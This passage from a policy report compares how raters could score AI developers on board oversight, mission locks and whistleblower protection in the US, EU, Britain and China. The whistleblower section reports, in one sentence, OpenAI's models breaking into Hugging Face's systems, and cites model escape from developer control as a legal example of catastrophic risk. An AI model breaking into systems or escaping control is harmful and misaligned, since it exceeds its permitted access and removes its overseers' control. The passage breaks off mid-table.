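Raters should still give credit to a party committee with mixed motives on the same terms as other boards. German employee representatives and American directors also have aims besides safety, and raters give their boards credit for real power and a duty to use it for safety. Zeng points out that state-owned firms often serve employees, local communities and the environment better than purely commercial firms do, so political aims can include protecting the public.

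Zeng explains that party organisations in state-owned firms answer to higher party authorities, and that nobody inside the firm can hold them to account. Some committee members have no post in the company, so the legal duties of directors do not apply to them. The committee may also settle a question before independent directors see it. Such a committee could block a dangerous release, but it could equally force one through, and directors who objected could do little about it. A rater who gives the committee credit for its power should therefore consider lowering the score for the board.

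Critics also point out that party committees rarely publish their decisions, but OpenAI's safety committee works in private too. Secrecy is a reason to withhold credit until a company provides evidence, but it does not prove that a committee does nothing.

The most serious objection is that political bodies may suppress bad news. In the inspection records that Fisman and Wang studied, politically connected firms had fewer reported violations but more deaths, which is consistent with this objection. Their study is about inspectors and former officials, so it can't establish that a party committee at an AI company would silence an engineer. Still, raters should not treat a lack of reported problems at a well-connected company as good news. Secrecy law may also make it harder for staff to report a danger to outsiders.

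The Future of Life Institute met a version of this problem in its July 2026 index. It attributed much of the rating of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own safety leadership, and criticised complete reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of extreme risks. That is a fair criticism of the companies. If a regulator makes every developer in a country run a test, the public is safer, but a rater cannot use the rule to judge which developer is better governed.

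### A rule for scoring state influence

Raters could apply the same rule in every country:

*A party organisation or state investor neither earns nor loses a company points by existing. The company earns credit if that body has a stated duty to oversee AI safety, power over releases and a record of using it. Documented interference with safety reporting counts against the company.*

The reason for the first part of the rule is that nearly every sizeable Chinese company must have a party organisation, so a bonus or penalty for having one would amount to scoring companies for being Chinese.

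The three conditions for credit fit the ladder for board oversight. A body that meets none of them does not change the company's score. A body that meets at least one can support the same levels as a board committee, on the same conditions, so a committee made up of the company's own executives can't raise the company's score above 2.

A company could meet these conditions without revealing much about its politics. It could publish the committee's terms of reference, or the clause in its articles that gives a state investor a veto over releases. To show that the committee or investor has used its power, the company could describe one release that was delayed, the kind of risk involved and what changed before the model came out. An order to remove politically sensitive answers would not count, because it does not address the danger the item covers.

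Raters need to treat regulatory power separately, because it belongs to the government and usually covers every developer in the country. The Fable 5 suspension should not raise Anthropic's score for board oversight, any more than the Commission's powers should raise Mistral's. A rater can describe these powers in a note on each country and score only what the company does about them. For example, a company might give a regulator its test results before it has to, or set up a procedure for withdrawing a model quickly if ordered to.

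The penalty requires evidence about a particular company. It would apply if a party secretary pressed an engineer to withdraw a safety complaint, if a state investor had a researcher dismissed for warning about a model, or if officials told managers to hide a test result and the managers agreed. The evidence could be a court record, an internal document or consistent accounts from several people, but not general knowledge about censorship in a country. The same penalty should apply if an American agency or a French investor does these things. If the company resisted, the rater should record the interference but not deduct points for it.

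On present evidence, the rule does not change any score on the oversight ladder. Z.ai stays at 1, because neither its state-backed investors nor its legal duty to accommodate the party comes with a known safety mandate. Mistral stays at a provisional 0 until a rater has checked its articles.

The rule holds Chinese companies' party committees to the same standard as Google DeepMind's internal councils, which also failed to earn credit as a board. Some critics will still find it too hard on Chinese companies, since party committees seldom publish anything and so will seldom earn credit. An easy first step for a Chinese developer that wants the points is to give a named body a written duty to oversee dangerous capabilities.

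Others will find it too lenient. A company's board may look independent on paper even though a party committee or regulator can override it, and a rule that ignores the committee's existence might miss this. Raters can treat such cases as they treat a parent company that can overrule its subsidiary. They should keep the credit for the board, name the body that can override it, and lower the score if there is evidence that this body has overridden the board to push a release through. If a state-owned developer's party committee decides major questions first, raters should score the committee and the board together, because the board alone may not be making the decision.

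## Scoring mission locks outside Delaware

A board with the power to stop a dangerous release may be reluctant to use it when caution is expensive, and shareholders may replace directors who use it too often. A mission lock is meant to prevent this, so a rater should ask whether a company's stated purpose would survive if it cost the owners a lot of money.

Suppose a developer's founding documents commit it to releasing only models that pass certain safety tests. Its newest model fails one, a rival has just released something similar, and the delay costs $50 million a day. If the shareholders can delete the commitment at next week's meeting, the company's mission is not locked. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University similarly said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

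A rater can examine any lock by asking five questions.

1. What purpose has the company written down? A charter or articles of association should count for more than a web page, which managers can edit at will.
2. Does the purpose name safety? A company can benefit humanity in many ways that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.
3. Who can change the purpose, and by what vote?
4. Who can enforce it if the managers ignore it?
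5. Who appoints the enforcers? People who owe their positions to the managers are unlikely to take them to court.

### What PBC status adds

Delaware requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, but the benefit doesn't have to relate to safety. The publicly traded PBCs that ABC News mentions include Warby Parker, which sells glasses, and Lemonade, which sells insurance.

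The directors must weigh profit, the stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. If the directors are well informed and have no conflict of interest, a court will uphold their decision unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it does not have to publish the report or hire an outside verifier.

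Shareholders can sue over how a company balances profit against the public interest only if they hold at least 2% of its shares between them. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. Listing can therefore make a suit much easier to bring. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), so a 2% stake would have cost about $19 billion. Even in a listed company, though, few shareholders have a financial reason to sue the company for putting profit ahead of the public.

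PBC status is also easy to drop. Delaware used to require two-thirds of the votes to turn a PBC into an ordinary company, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the charter requires more.

xAI shows how quietly a company can give up a similar status. No outside body had to approve its decision to stop being a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2024, and the public learned of it only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is an ordinary Texas company.

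PBC status makes it easier for directors to refuse a high bid from an unsuitable owner. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's offer on such grounds. But this helps only directors who already want to protect the mission, so PBC status alone deserves little credit.

### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic has added an enforcer to its PBC status. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". "Responsibly" suggests safety without mentioning it. The original 2021 wording referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", according to charter documents that Willison (2026) examined. Anthropic had thus already changed its purpose once, though the new wording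 is arguably closer to safety.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors through a special Class T share. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an initial right to choose one of five directors, rising to three. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Trust could choose four of seven.

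Anthropic completed its stock market listing on 20 November 2026. Just before the listing, it created another special share, Class F, for a company owned by its seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), new share issues cannot dilute it, and it disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If a majority of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the ordinary voting shares.

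The listing therefore left outside investors with very little control. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, but both hold shares without general votes, so neither can vote out the directors for delaying a model.

Under the original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to this clause when outsiders did not know how large the majority had to be. A later reading of the charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, was more reassuring. It found that the company could not take away the Trust's powers while the Class T share existed, and that only the Trust could decide to convert that share. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, also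 found no override in the charter, but suspected that the trust agreement, then still private, contained one.

Anthropic filed the trust agreement in October. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. Employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters.

This is a real obstacle to abandoning the mission, since employees who care about safety could refuse to go along with the founders. But if the Trust's directors delayed a model for a year and the share price halved, the founders and employees would lose a lot of money, and together they could remove the obstacle. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their incentive to do so, but many employees have made no such pledge.

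The power to enforce the trust agreement also belongs mostly to insiders. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can each enforce it. Members of the public cannot, and other investors can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the eligible votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit.

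The trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors, which protects them from managers and investors. But the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. In October its members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was vacant.

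The Trust has also been slow to use its main power, which is to elect directors. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops described the board. During those months, directors chosen by the Trust held only three of the six filled seats, and Anthropic's chief executive could usually break a tie. A rater who recorded only that the Trust "elects a majority" would have missed this.

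Contracts can also weaken a lock. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure, fall due in the year after September 2026. A long launch delay would leave the company paying for computers that weren't earning money. But Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could probably afford to wait for some time. Sharma suggests that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch, and a company that published such a plan would give raters useful evidence.

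### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit business in 2019, which became a PBC in the reorganisation of October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI says the business and the foundation that controls it have the same mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Like Anthropic's purpose, this mission doesn't mention safety. A manager could use it to justify releasing a powerful model quickly.

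OpenAI first proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business, according to Delaware News. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because they supervise charities. Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* says that Delaware's attorney general checked that profit would not dilute the safety mission, that the nonprofit would keep control, and that it would receive fair treatment in the reorganisation.

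Under the resulting structure, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, although it owns only 26% of the shares. The conditions also protect the safety committee's right to halt releases, which partly makes up for the mission's vagueness.

OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence that any American developer's mission lock has worked under pressure. The company wanted a structure that would have been easier to finance, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it keep the nonprofit in control. Voters elect both attorneys general, so neither OpenAI nor its investors appoint them. The California Attorney General (2025) also obtained a promise that OpenAI would keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the business in California, which makes it harder for the company to leave the state's jurisdiction. The promise is subject to the boards'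 legal duties.

Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter later testified that the safety committee had twice requested delays, which is evidence against Weissman's claim. But Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that foundation directors who also sit on the company's board may be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

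OpenAI's mission lock has stronger enforcement than Anthropic's because a public official can go to court if the company breaks its promises, but the people who use the lock day to day are less independent. If OpenAI lists its shares, a rater should check whether the foundation keeps its right to choose the directors and the conditions remain in force.

### French companies with a mission

In 2019 France created the *société à mission* (company with a mission), a status that an existing company can adopt by changing its articles. Mistral could therefore adopt it and remain an SAS. The articles must state the company's reason for being and the social and environmental objectives it will pursue. The company chooses the objectives, and the law does not require any of them to concern safety.

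The law requires much stricter checks than Delaware's. A mission committee, separate from the company's management and including at least one employee, monitors progress and reports to the shareholders every year. It can demand any document it needs. A company with fewer than 50 employees can appoint one person instead of a committee. An accredited outside verifier also examines whether the company is meeting its objectives, usually every two years, and the company must publish the verifier's opinion.

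The penalty for missing an objective is mild. If the verifier finds that the company has missed one, a public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to make the company stop calling itself a *société à mission*. The court cannot use this procedure to make the company pursue its objectives. An AI developer that released a dangerous model in breach of its mission might lose the label but keep selling the model.

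The company also has a lot of influence over the people who check it, because it decides how to choose the committee's members and it selects and pays the verifier. In an ordinary French public company, shareholders can remove the mission from the articles with two-thirds of the votes. In an SAS, the articles set the required vote, so the founders could make the mission very hard or very easy to remove.

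Danone, the food company, adopted the status in June 2020 with more than 99% of shareholders' votes. Less than a year later, its board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change, after activist investors complained about the company's results. Danone kept its status and its objectives, but they did not protect Faber. An AI executive who insisted on an expensive delay could be removed in the same way.

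Mistral has not presented itself as a *société à mission*, and a rater can check whether it has that status in France's national business register. If Mistral adopted the status with an objective on dangerous capabilities, it should earn some credit because an outside verifier would publish an opinion on its progress. It should earn much more only if it also gave someone a veto over changes to that objective.

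### Foundation ownership in Denmark and Germany

A foundation that owns a company can provide a much stronger lock, because the foundation has no owners who could profit by abandoning its purpose. Denmark has many such foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls about three-quarters of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

Under Danish law, a founder permanently gives up any assets put into a foundation of this kind. The board must follow the foundation's charter, and changes to the charter need a public authority's approval. The authority also supervises the board and can remove members who seriously neglect their duties. Similarly, a German foundation can change its purpose only in limited circumstances and with a state authority's approval.

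Research led by the Danish economist Steen Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies survive longer than others, borrow less and replace their managers less often. This is good evidence that foundation ownership is durable, but it doesn't show that these companies are more careful with dangerous products.

Foundations can also use their power for commercial reasons. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the Novo Nordisk Foundation pushed for faster changes to the company's board. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over as chair. Few AI developers have an overseer that can act so decisively, but the foundation was acting to protect the business. Its charter commits it to providing a stable basis for the Novo companies' business as well as to scientific and humanitarian causes.

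A rater also has to check who holds a company's voting rights. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of Bosch, the German engineering company, but has almost no say in running it. A separate trust company holds about 93% of the votes, so a rater should score the trust company rather than the foundation.

No leading European AI developer belongs to a foundation. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, raised money in 2023 from investors that included Bosch and the retailer Schwarz Group, both mainly owned by foundations. But a foundation that owns an investor does not lock the startup's purpose. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, is a closer match. Its main shareholder is a nonprofit foundation, and it runs an AI assistant, Lumo. However, Proton builds Lumo on other developers' models, and its mission is privacy.

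The main obstacle is probably money. A foundation that wants to keep control has to limit how many votes it sells, and frontier developers need enormous amounts of capital. But Novo Nordisk and OpenAI have shown that a company can raise money while a foundation keeps control.

### Possible locks in Chinese companies

China has no direct equivalent of the PBC, but three arrangements could do part of the job.

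The most common mission lock outside Delaware is a founder's control. Under Chinese law, a limited liability company such as DeepSeek can use its articles to divide votes differently from shares. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that he puts research ahead of quick profits, and his control has helped him to do that. It protects the company from impatient investors, but it doesn't protect the public if he changes his mind, sells the company or dies, because nobody else has the job of enforcing his intentions. Anthropic's founders' share has the same weakness, so a rater should give credit for the Trust but not for the share.

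A state shareholder with a veto could be a more durable enforcer because it doesn't depend on one person, but it would enforce its own aims. If a state fund can block any decision that threatens "national leadership in AI", and engineers want to postpone a model for six months because it can help with cyberattacks, the fund could argue that the delay breaches the company's purpose. Locking in political or industrial aims may therefore make a company less safe by removing managers' freedom to put safety first.

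The third possibility is a safety purpose in the company's articles. Chinese law makes the articles binding on shareholders, directors and senior managers, and changing them takes at least two-thirds of the votes. Shareholders can ask a court to cancel a company resolution that violates the articles, normally within 60 days. A Chinese developer could therefore write a commitment on dangerous capabilities into its articles and let an independent shareholder defend it.

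Alibaba has a very strong lock of another kind. Its partnership has the right to nominate most of the directors, and shareholders need 95% of the votes cast to take that right away, a much higher threshold than most companies set. But the partners' task is to preserve Alibaba's culture and its mission "to make it easy to do business anywhere", so a rater should give this lock no credit for safety.

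### How an ordinary company can earn credit

None of the five questions requires a special legal status. An ordinary company could write a safety commitment into its articles, give one share to an independent charity, and require the charity's consent to any change in the commitment. The charity should also have the right to see test results and go to court. If the charity chose its own trustees, the company's managers could not replace them with friends.

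Ecosia, a German search engine that uses its profits to plant trees, did something similar in 2018. It is an ordinary private limited company, but an outside foundation holds a share with a veto over any sale of the company or change to its core rules. An AI developer could copy this arrangement in most countries. It would be especially easy for Mistral, because French law lets an SAS set many of its own governance rules in its articles.

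The outside shareholder matters because a high voting threshold alone gives little protection when a few people hold most of the shares. If three founders own all the other shares, requiring 90% of the votes just means that they all have to agree. Even if they did, the charity could veto the change.

Raters could use three levels of credit. A company earns low credit if its owners or managers can drop the purpose by themselves. It earns medium credit if someone else can enforce the purpose or block changes to it, but either insiders can get around them or the purpose does not clearly cover safety. High credit requires a binding commitment to safety and an enforcer whom neither owners nor managers can remove. A purpose unrelated to safety earns no credit.

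| Structure | Written purpose | Names safety? | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Who appoints the enforcers | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBC status alone | A public benefit in the charter | Only if the company chooses | Shareholders, usually by simple majority | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Nobody, since they buy their shares | Low |
| Anthropic | Responsible AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Indirectly | Founders and employees together can overrule the Trust | Trustees, the company, the founders' company and large shareholders | Trustees choose their successors | Medium |
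| OpenAI | AI that benefits all of humanity | Yes, in the attorneys general's conditions | The foundation, under the attorneys general's supervision | The foundation and the attorneys general | The foundation's board chooses its members, and voters elect the attorneys general | High, if the conditions stay in force |
| *Société à mission* | Social and environmental objectives in the articles | Only if the company chooses | Shareholders, by two-thirds or as an SAS's articles provide | A prosecutor or interested person, who can only have the label removed | The company chooses its committee and verifier | Low, or medium with a safety objective |
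| Danish foundation ownership | The foundation's charter | Rarely | The foundation's board, with a public authority's approval | The board and the authority | The charter sets the rules for the board, and the state runs the authority | High only if the charter names safety |
| Ordinary company with entrenched articles | A commitment in the articles | Yes, if the company writes it that way | Shareholders, with an independent charity's consent | The charity | The charity's own trustees | Medium to high |

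## Comparing the legal protection of whistleblowers

A safety committee or a trust can act on a bad test result only if someone tells it, and the people who know are usually employees who could lose their jobs for speaking up. Many developers promise not to punish them, but how much that promise protects them depends on whether a court will enforce it.

A company might give all its staff the same promise never to retaliate against anyone who raises a safety concern in good faith. If it dismisses an engineer in Paris for warning about a model, a French court can cancel the dismissal regardless of its policy. An engineer dismissed for the same warning in most American states would need a statute that covers it, since employers there can dismiss staff without a reason and often state that their policies are not contracts.

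Raters therefore need to know the law in the places where a company's safety staff work, which may be far from its headquarters. Google DeepMind's staff in London mostly rely on British law, while their colleagues in California mostly rely on California law.

The score for whether staff are safe from retaliation should reflect both the law and the company's policy. When an item measures the quality of the policy itself, the score should reflect only what the company adds to the law, because otherwise Mistral would earn points for rules that bind every employer of its size in France.

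### California and Illinois

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, so they offer little protection to people who report dangers that are legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and OpenAI backed down only after press coverage. He and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

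California responded with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

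SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities clearly qualifies. A programmer who builds the chat interface and overhears that managers have hidden a test result probably doesn't, and neither does an outside contractor.

A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a chemical weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's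 control.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. An employee who had foreseen the break-in, but expected it to cost only a few million dollars, could not have relied on the danger provision. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the threshold for this reason, but they overlook the separate protection for reporting breaches of SB 53.

The law's whistleblower provisions cover dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, even one trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

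SB 53 protects an employee who reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. It does not protect reports to journalists or to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports.

Large developers must provide an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. They must update an employee who makes a report every month on the investigation, and share reports at least once a quarter with their officers and directors, except any accused in the report. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the requirement to tell employees about their rights.

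The rules on proof may matter most in court. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and an employee in her position can seldom prove why she was dismissed.

SB 53 makes it easier for an employee to challenge her dismissal. She has to show only that her report contributed to it, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, and the company may have to pay her legal fees if she wins. However, the OpenAI executive had raised concerns about child safety, which would probably not have met the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

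Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it has the same company thresholds, definition of a covered employee and duty to provide monthly updates. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* adds the state's emergency management agency to the bodies that can receive reports. Employees have no right to sue under the act itself.

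Employees in Illinois can instead sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which is much broader than SB 53. It protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's conduct poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of casualties and covers reports to a government agency, a supervisor or a board member. The programmer who overheard the conversation about the hidden result would have protection in Chicago that she lacks in San Francisco. But few leading developers do much of their safety research in Illinois, so SB 53 probably matters to more people.

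From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information every year about reports from covered employees. This will give raters their first official evidence of whether staff use the law.

### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adds no protection for whistleblowers. An early version had a section on retaliation that also covered contractors. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that the amendments signed in March 2026 removed that section, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier amendment.

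New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, but since 2022 the state's labour law has protected employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body, though not if the danger is imminent or they expect the employer to destroy evidence. New York can thus protect more of a developer's staff than California does, and a rater who looked only at New York's AI law would underrate the state.

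No US federal law protects private-sector staff who report AI dangers in general. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of dangers as well as illegal acts, but only for government employees. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend a similar standard to AI companies and add dangers to national security. It would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep disputes out of court. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The draft Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections.

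None of these proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them on 20 August 2026. The defence bill has to pass every year, so a rater should check whether the final text kept the amendment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer bills that were before Congress on 4 December. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would remain in force.

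Federal securities law already protects some whistleblowers at AI developers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If Meta, Anthropic or SpaceX told investors that a model was safe while hiding a test that showed otherwise, an employee who reported it might be protected. This protection depends on whether the company misled its investors, so it would not cover an employee who reported a severe risk that the company was taking openly.

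### The European Union and France

The EU Whistleblowing Directive sets minimum standards that member states must write into their own laws. It protects people who report a breach they learned of through their work, including former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report.

The directive requires private employers with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel and meet the seven-day and three-month deadlines. It also lets workers skip that channel and report directly to a public authority.

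The directive protects disclosure to the press under narrower conditions. A whistleblower must normally have reported to an authority first and seen no appropriate action within the time limit. She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also go public immediately if the authority would probably not act, for instance because it is colluding with the company, or if reporting to it would expose her to retaliation.

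Employees have an even lighter burden of proof than under SB 53. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had other good reasons. A confidentiality agreement cannot take these rights away.

The directive's main limit is that it covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields. These did not include AI in 2019, but the EU's AI Act added it with effect from 2 August 2026. Before that date, people who reported a breach of the AI Act had to connect it to another field, such as product safety or data protection, to be protected. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can use the tool anonymously and in any official EU language, and the office can reply with questions. For about the first eight months,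 however, the directive did not clearly protect people who used it to report breaches of the AI Act.

The restriction to breaches matters less for frontier AI because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. A company that ignores a dangerous test result has therefore probably broken the law. These duties are presumed to apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The directive also covers attempts to conceal a breach.

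France's 2016 law, strengthened in 2022, goes further and protects a person who reports a threat or harm to the public interest, even if nobody has broken a rule. The whistleblower must act in good faith and receive no direct payment for the report. An engineer at Mistral could therefore report a dangerous model without first working out which provision of the AI Act applied.

She could report to the company, a competent regulator, a court or the *Défenseur des droits*, an independent ombudsman. The ombudsman can forward the report and give an opinion on whether she qualifies as a whistleblower. Retaliation has no legal effect, so a court can reinstate her. It can also order the employer to advance her legal costs. Anyone who obstructs a report risks a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. But the law does not protect the disclosure of defence secrets, which could matter at a company that sells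 to the armed forces, as Mistral does.

### Britain

Britain's 1998 whistleblowing law protects most workers, including agency staff, if they reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and shows one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. A likely danger to anyone's health or safety is enough, so the law covers disclosures about AI dangers even when no rule has been broken. It also covers disclosures that someone is deliberately hiding evidence of such a danger.

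The law's weak point is the choice of outside bodies a worker can report to. A worker can easily get protection for telling the employer or a regulator on an official list, which includes regulators for data protection and workplace safety. The government has not traditionally listed a body for frontier AI, so raters should check whether it has since added one. To be protected when telling anyone else, such as a journalist or the government's own AI Security Institute, the worker must believe that the information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and behave reasonably. She must also have already told the employer or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious matters.

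In Britain, dismissal is automatically unfair if the disclosure was the main reason for it, and compensation has no upper limit. A worker has seven days after losing her job to ask the tribunal to continue her salary until the full hearing. Most British employers have no legal duty to provide a reporting channel, so a company's own policy adds more there than in France.

### China

The Future of Life Institute states that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers. This is too broad a claim about whistleblowing in general, but it is close to the truth for AI.

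China has no single whistleblower law. It has a set of rules for particular fields, and some of them closely resemble American ones.

- **Workplace safety:** Employees can report hazards and refuse dangerous orders. Their employer cannot cut their pay or end their contract for doing so. The authorities pay rewards of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for some reports.
- **Market regulation:** Since December 2021, people who report serious violations involving food, medicine or unsafe products can receive up to 1 million yuan.
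- **Securities:** The Securities Law, as revised in 2019, forbids a company to dismiss an employee or change her contract because she reported it to the regulator.
- **Official corruption:** Rules from 2016 list ten kinds of retaliation against people who report crimes by officials. They also provide for physical protection and rewards.

In September 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, sought to extend this approach by calling on regulators to set up systems for whistleblowers and insider reports, with large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or major risks. That description fits an AI engineer who reports a major risk, but the document is a policy instruction, and she cannot sue an employer for ignoring it.

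None of the sector rules clearly covers dangerous AI capabilities. Workplace safety law concerns accidents in the course of business, such as fires and explosions, and would be hard to apply to a model that helps someone build a weapon. The corruption rules apply only if an official is involved. The Cybersecurity Law comes closer because it allows anyone to report conduct that endangers network security and requires the authorities to keep the person's identity confidential. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also give users a right to complain to regulators about unlawful services. Neither expressly forbids a developer from dismissing an employee for making a report.

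General employment law in China gives whistleblowers some protection, because employers can dismiss staff only on grounds that the law lists. An employee who wins a claim for unlawful dismissal can ask for her job back or for double severance, about two months' pay for each year of service, with a cap for high earners. An engineer who had spent three years at a developer might get six months' pay. She would lose, however, if the company proved a lawful ground, such as a serious breach of its confidentiality rules.

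Two well-known cases suggest how protection works in practice in China. In 2018 drug inspectors acting on a tip, reportedly from an insider, found that the vaccine maker Changchun Changsheng had falsified production records, and the authorities fined it 9.1 billion yuan. In December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned fellow doctors in a private chat group about patients with a disease that resembled SARS. Police reprimanded him for spreading false information, and withdrew the reprimand only after he had died of Covid-19. The regulator wanted to act on the tip about the vaccine maker, whereas Li's warning spread outside official channels when local officials did not want it to. Two cases can't establish a general pattern, but these are consistent with Chinese law, which rewards people for reporting to the state and penalizes them for informing the public.

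Several laws make it dangerous to talk to the press. Spreading rumours that disturb public order can lead to several days in police detention. Fabricating facts that damage a company's reputation can lead to up to two years in prison. A post that names a manager can also lead to a charge of criminal defamation, and courts can treat a false post as serious once 5,000 people have viewed it. These offences require the information to be false, but an engineer may be unable to prove that her warning is true without publishing confidential test results.

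In China, whistleblowers face the heaviest penalties for disclosures to foreigners. Sending state secrets or "intelligence" abroad normally brings five to ten years in prison, and up to life in the most serious cases. Intelligence can include unclassified information that bears on national security, and nobody can be sure in advance that a test of a model's hacking skills doesn't count. Passing a company's trade secrets to a foreign organisation is a separate crime. A rater abroad should therefore never encourage staff of a Chinese developer to send internal documents.

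Other countries restrict disclosure too. Britain's law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. But China's categories of restricted disclosure are broader and vaguer, and its courts are less independent of the authorities that apply them.

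### The systems side by side

| Place | Who has protection | AI dangers that break no law | Outside bodies | Press | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
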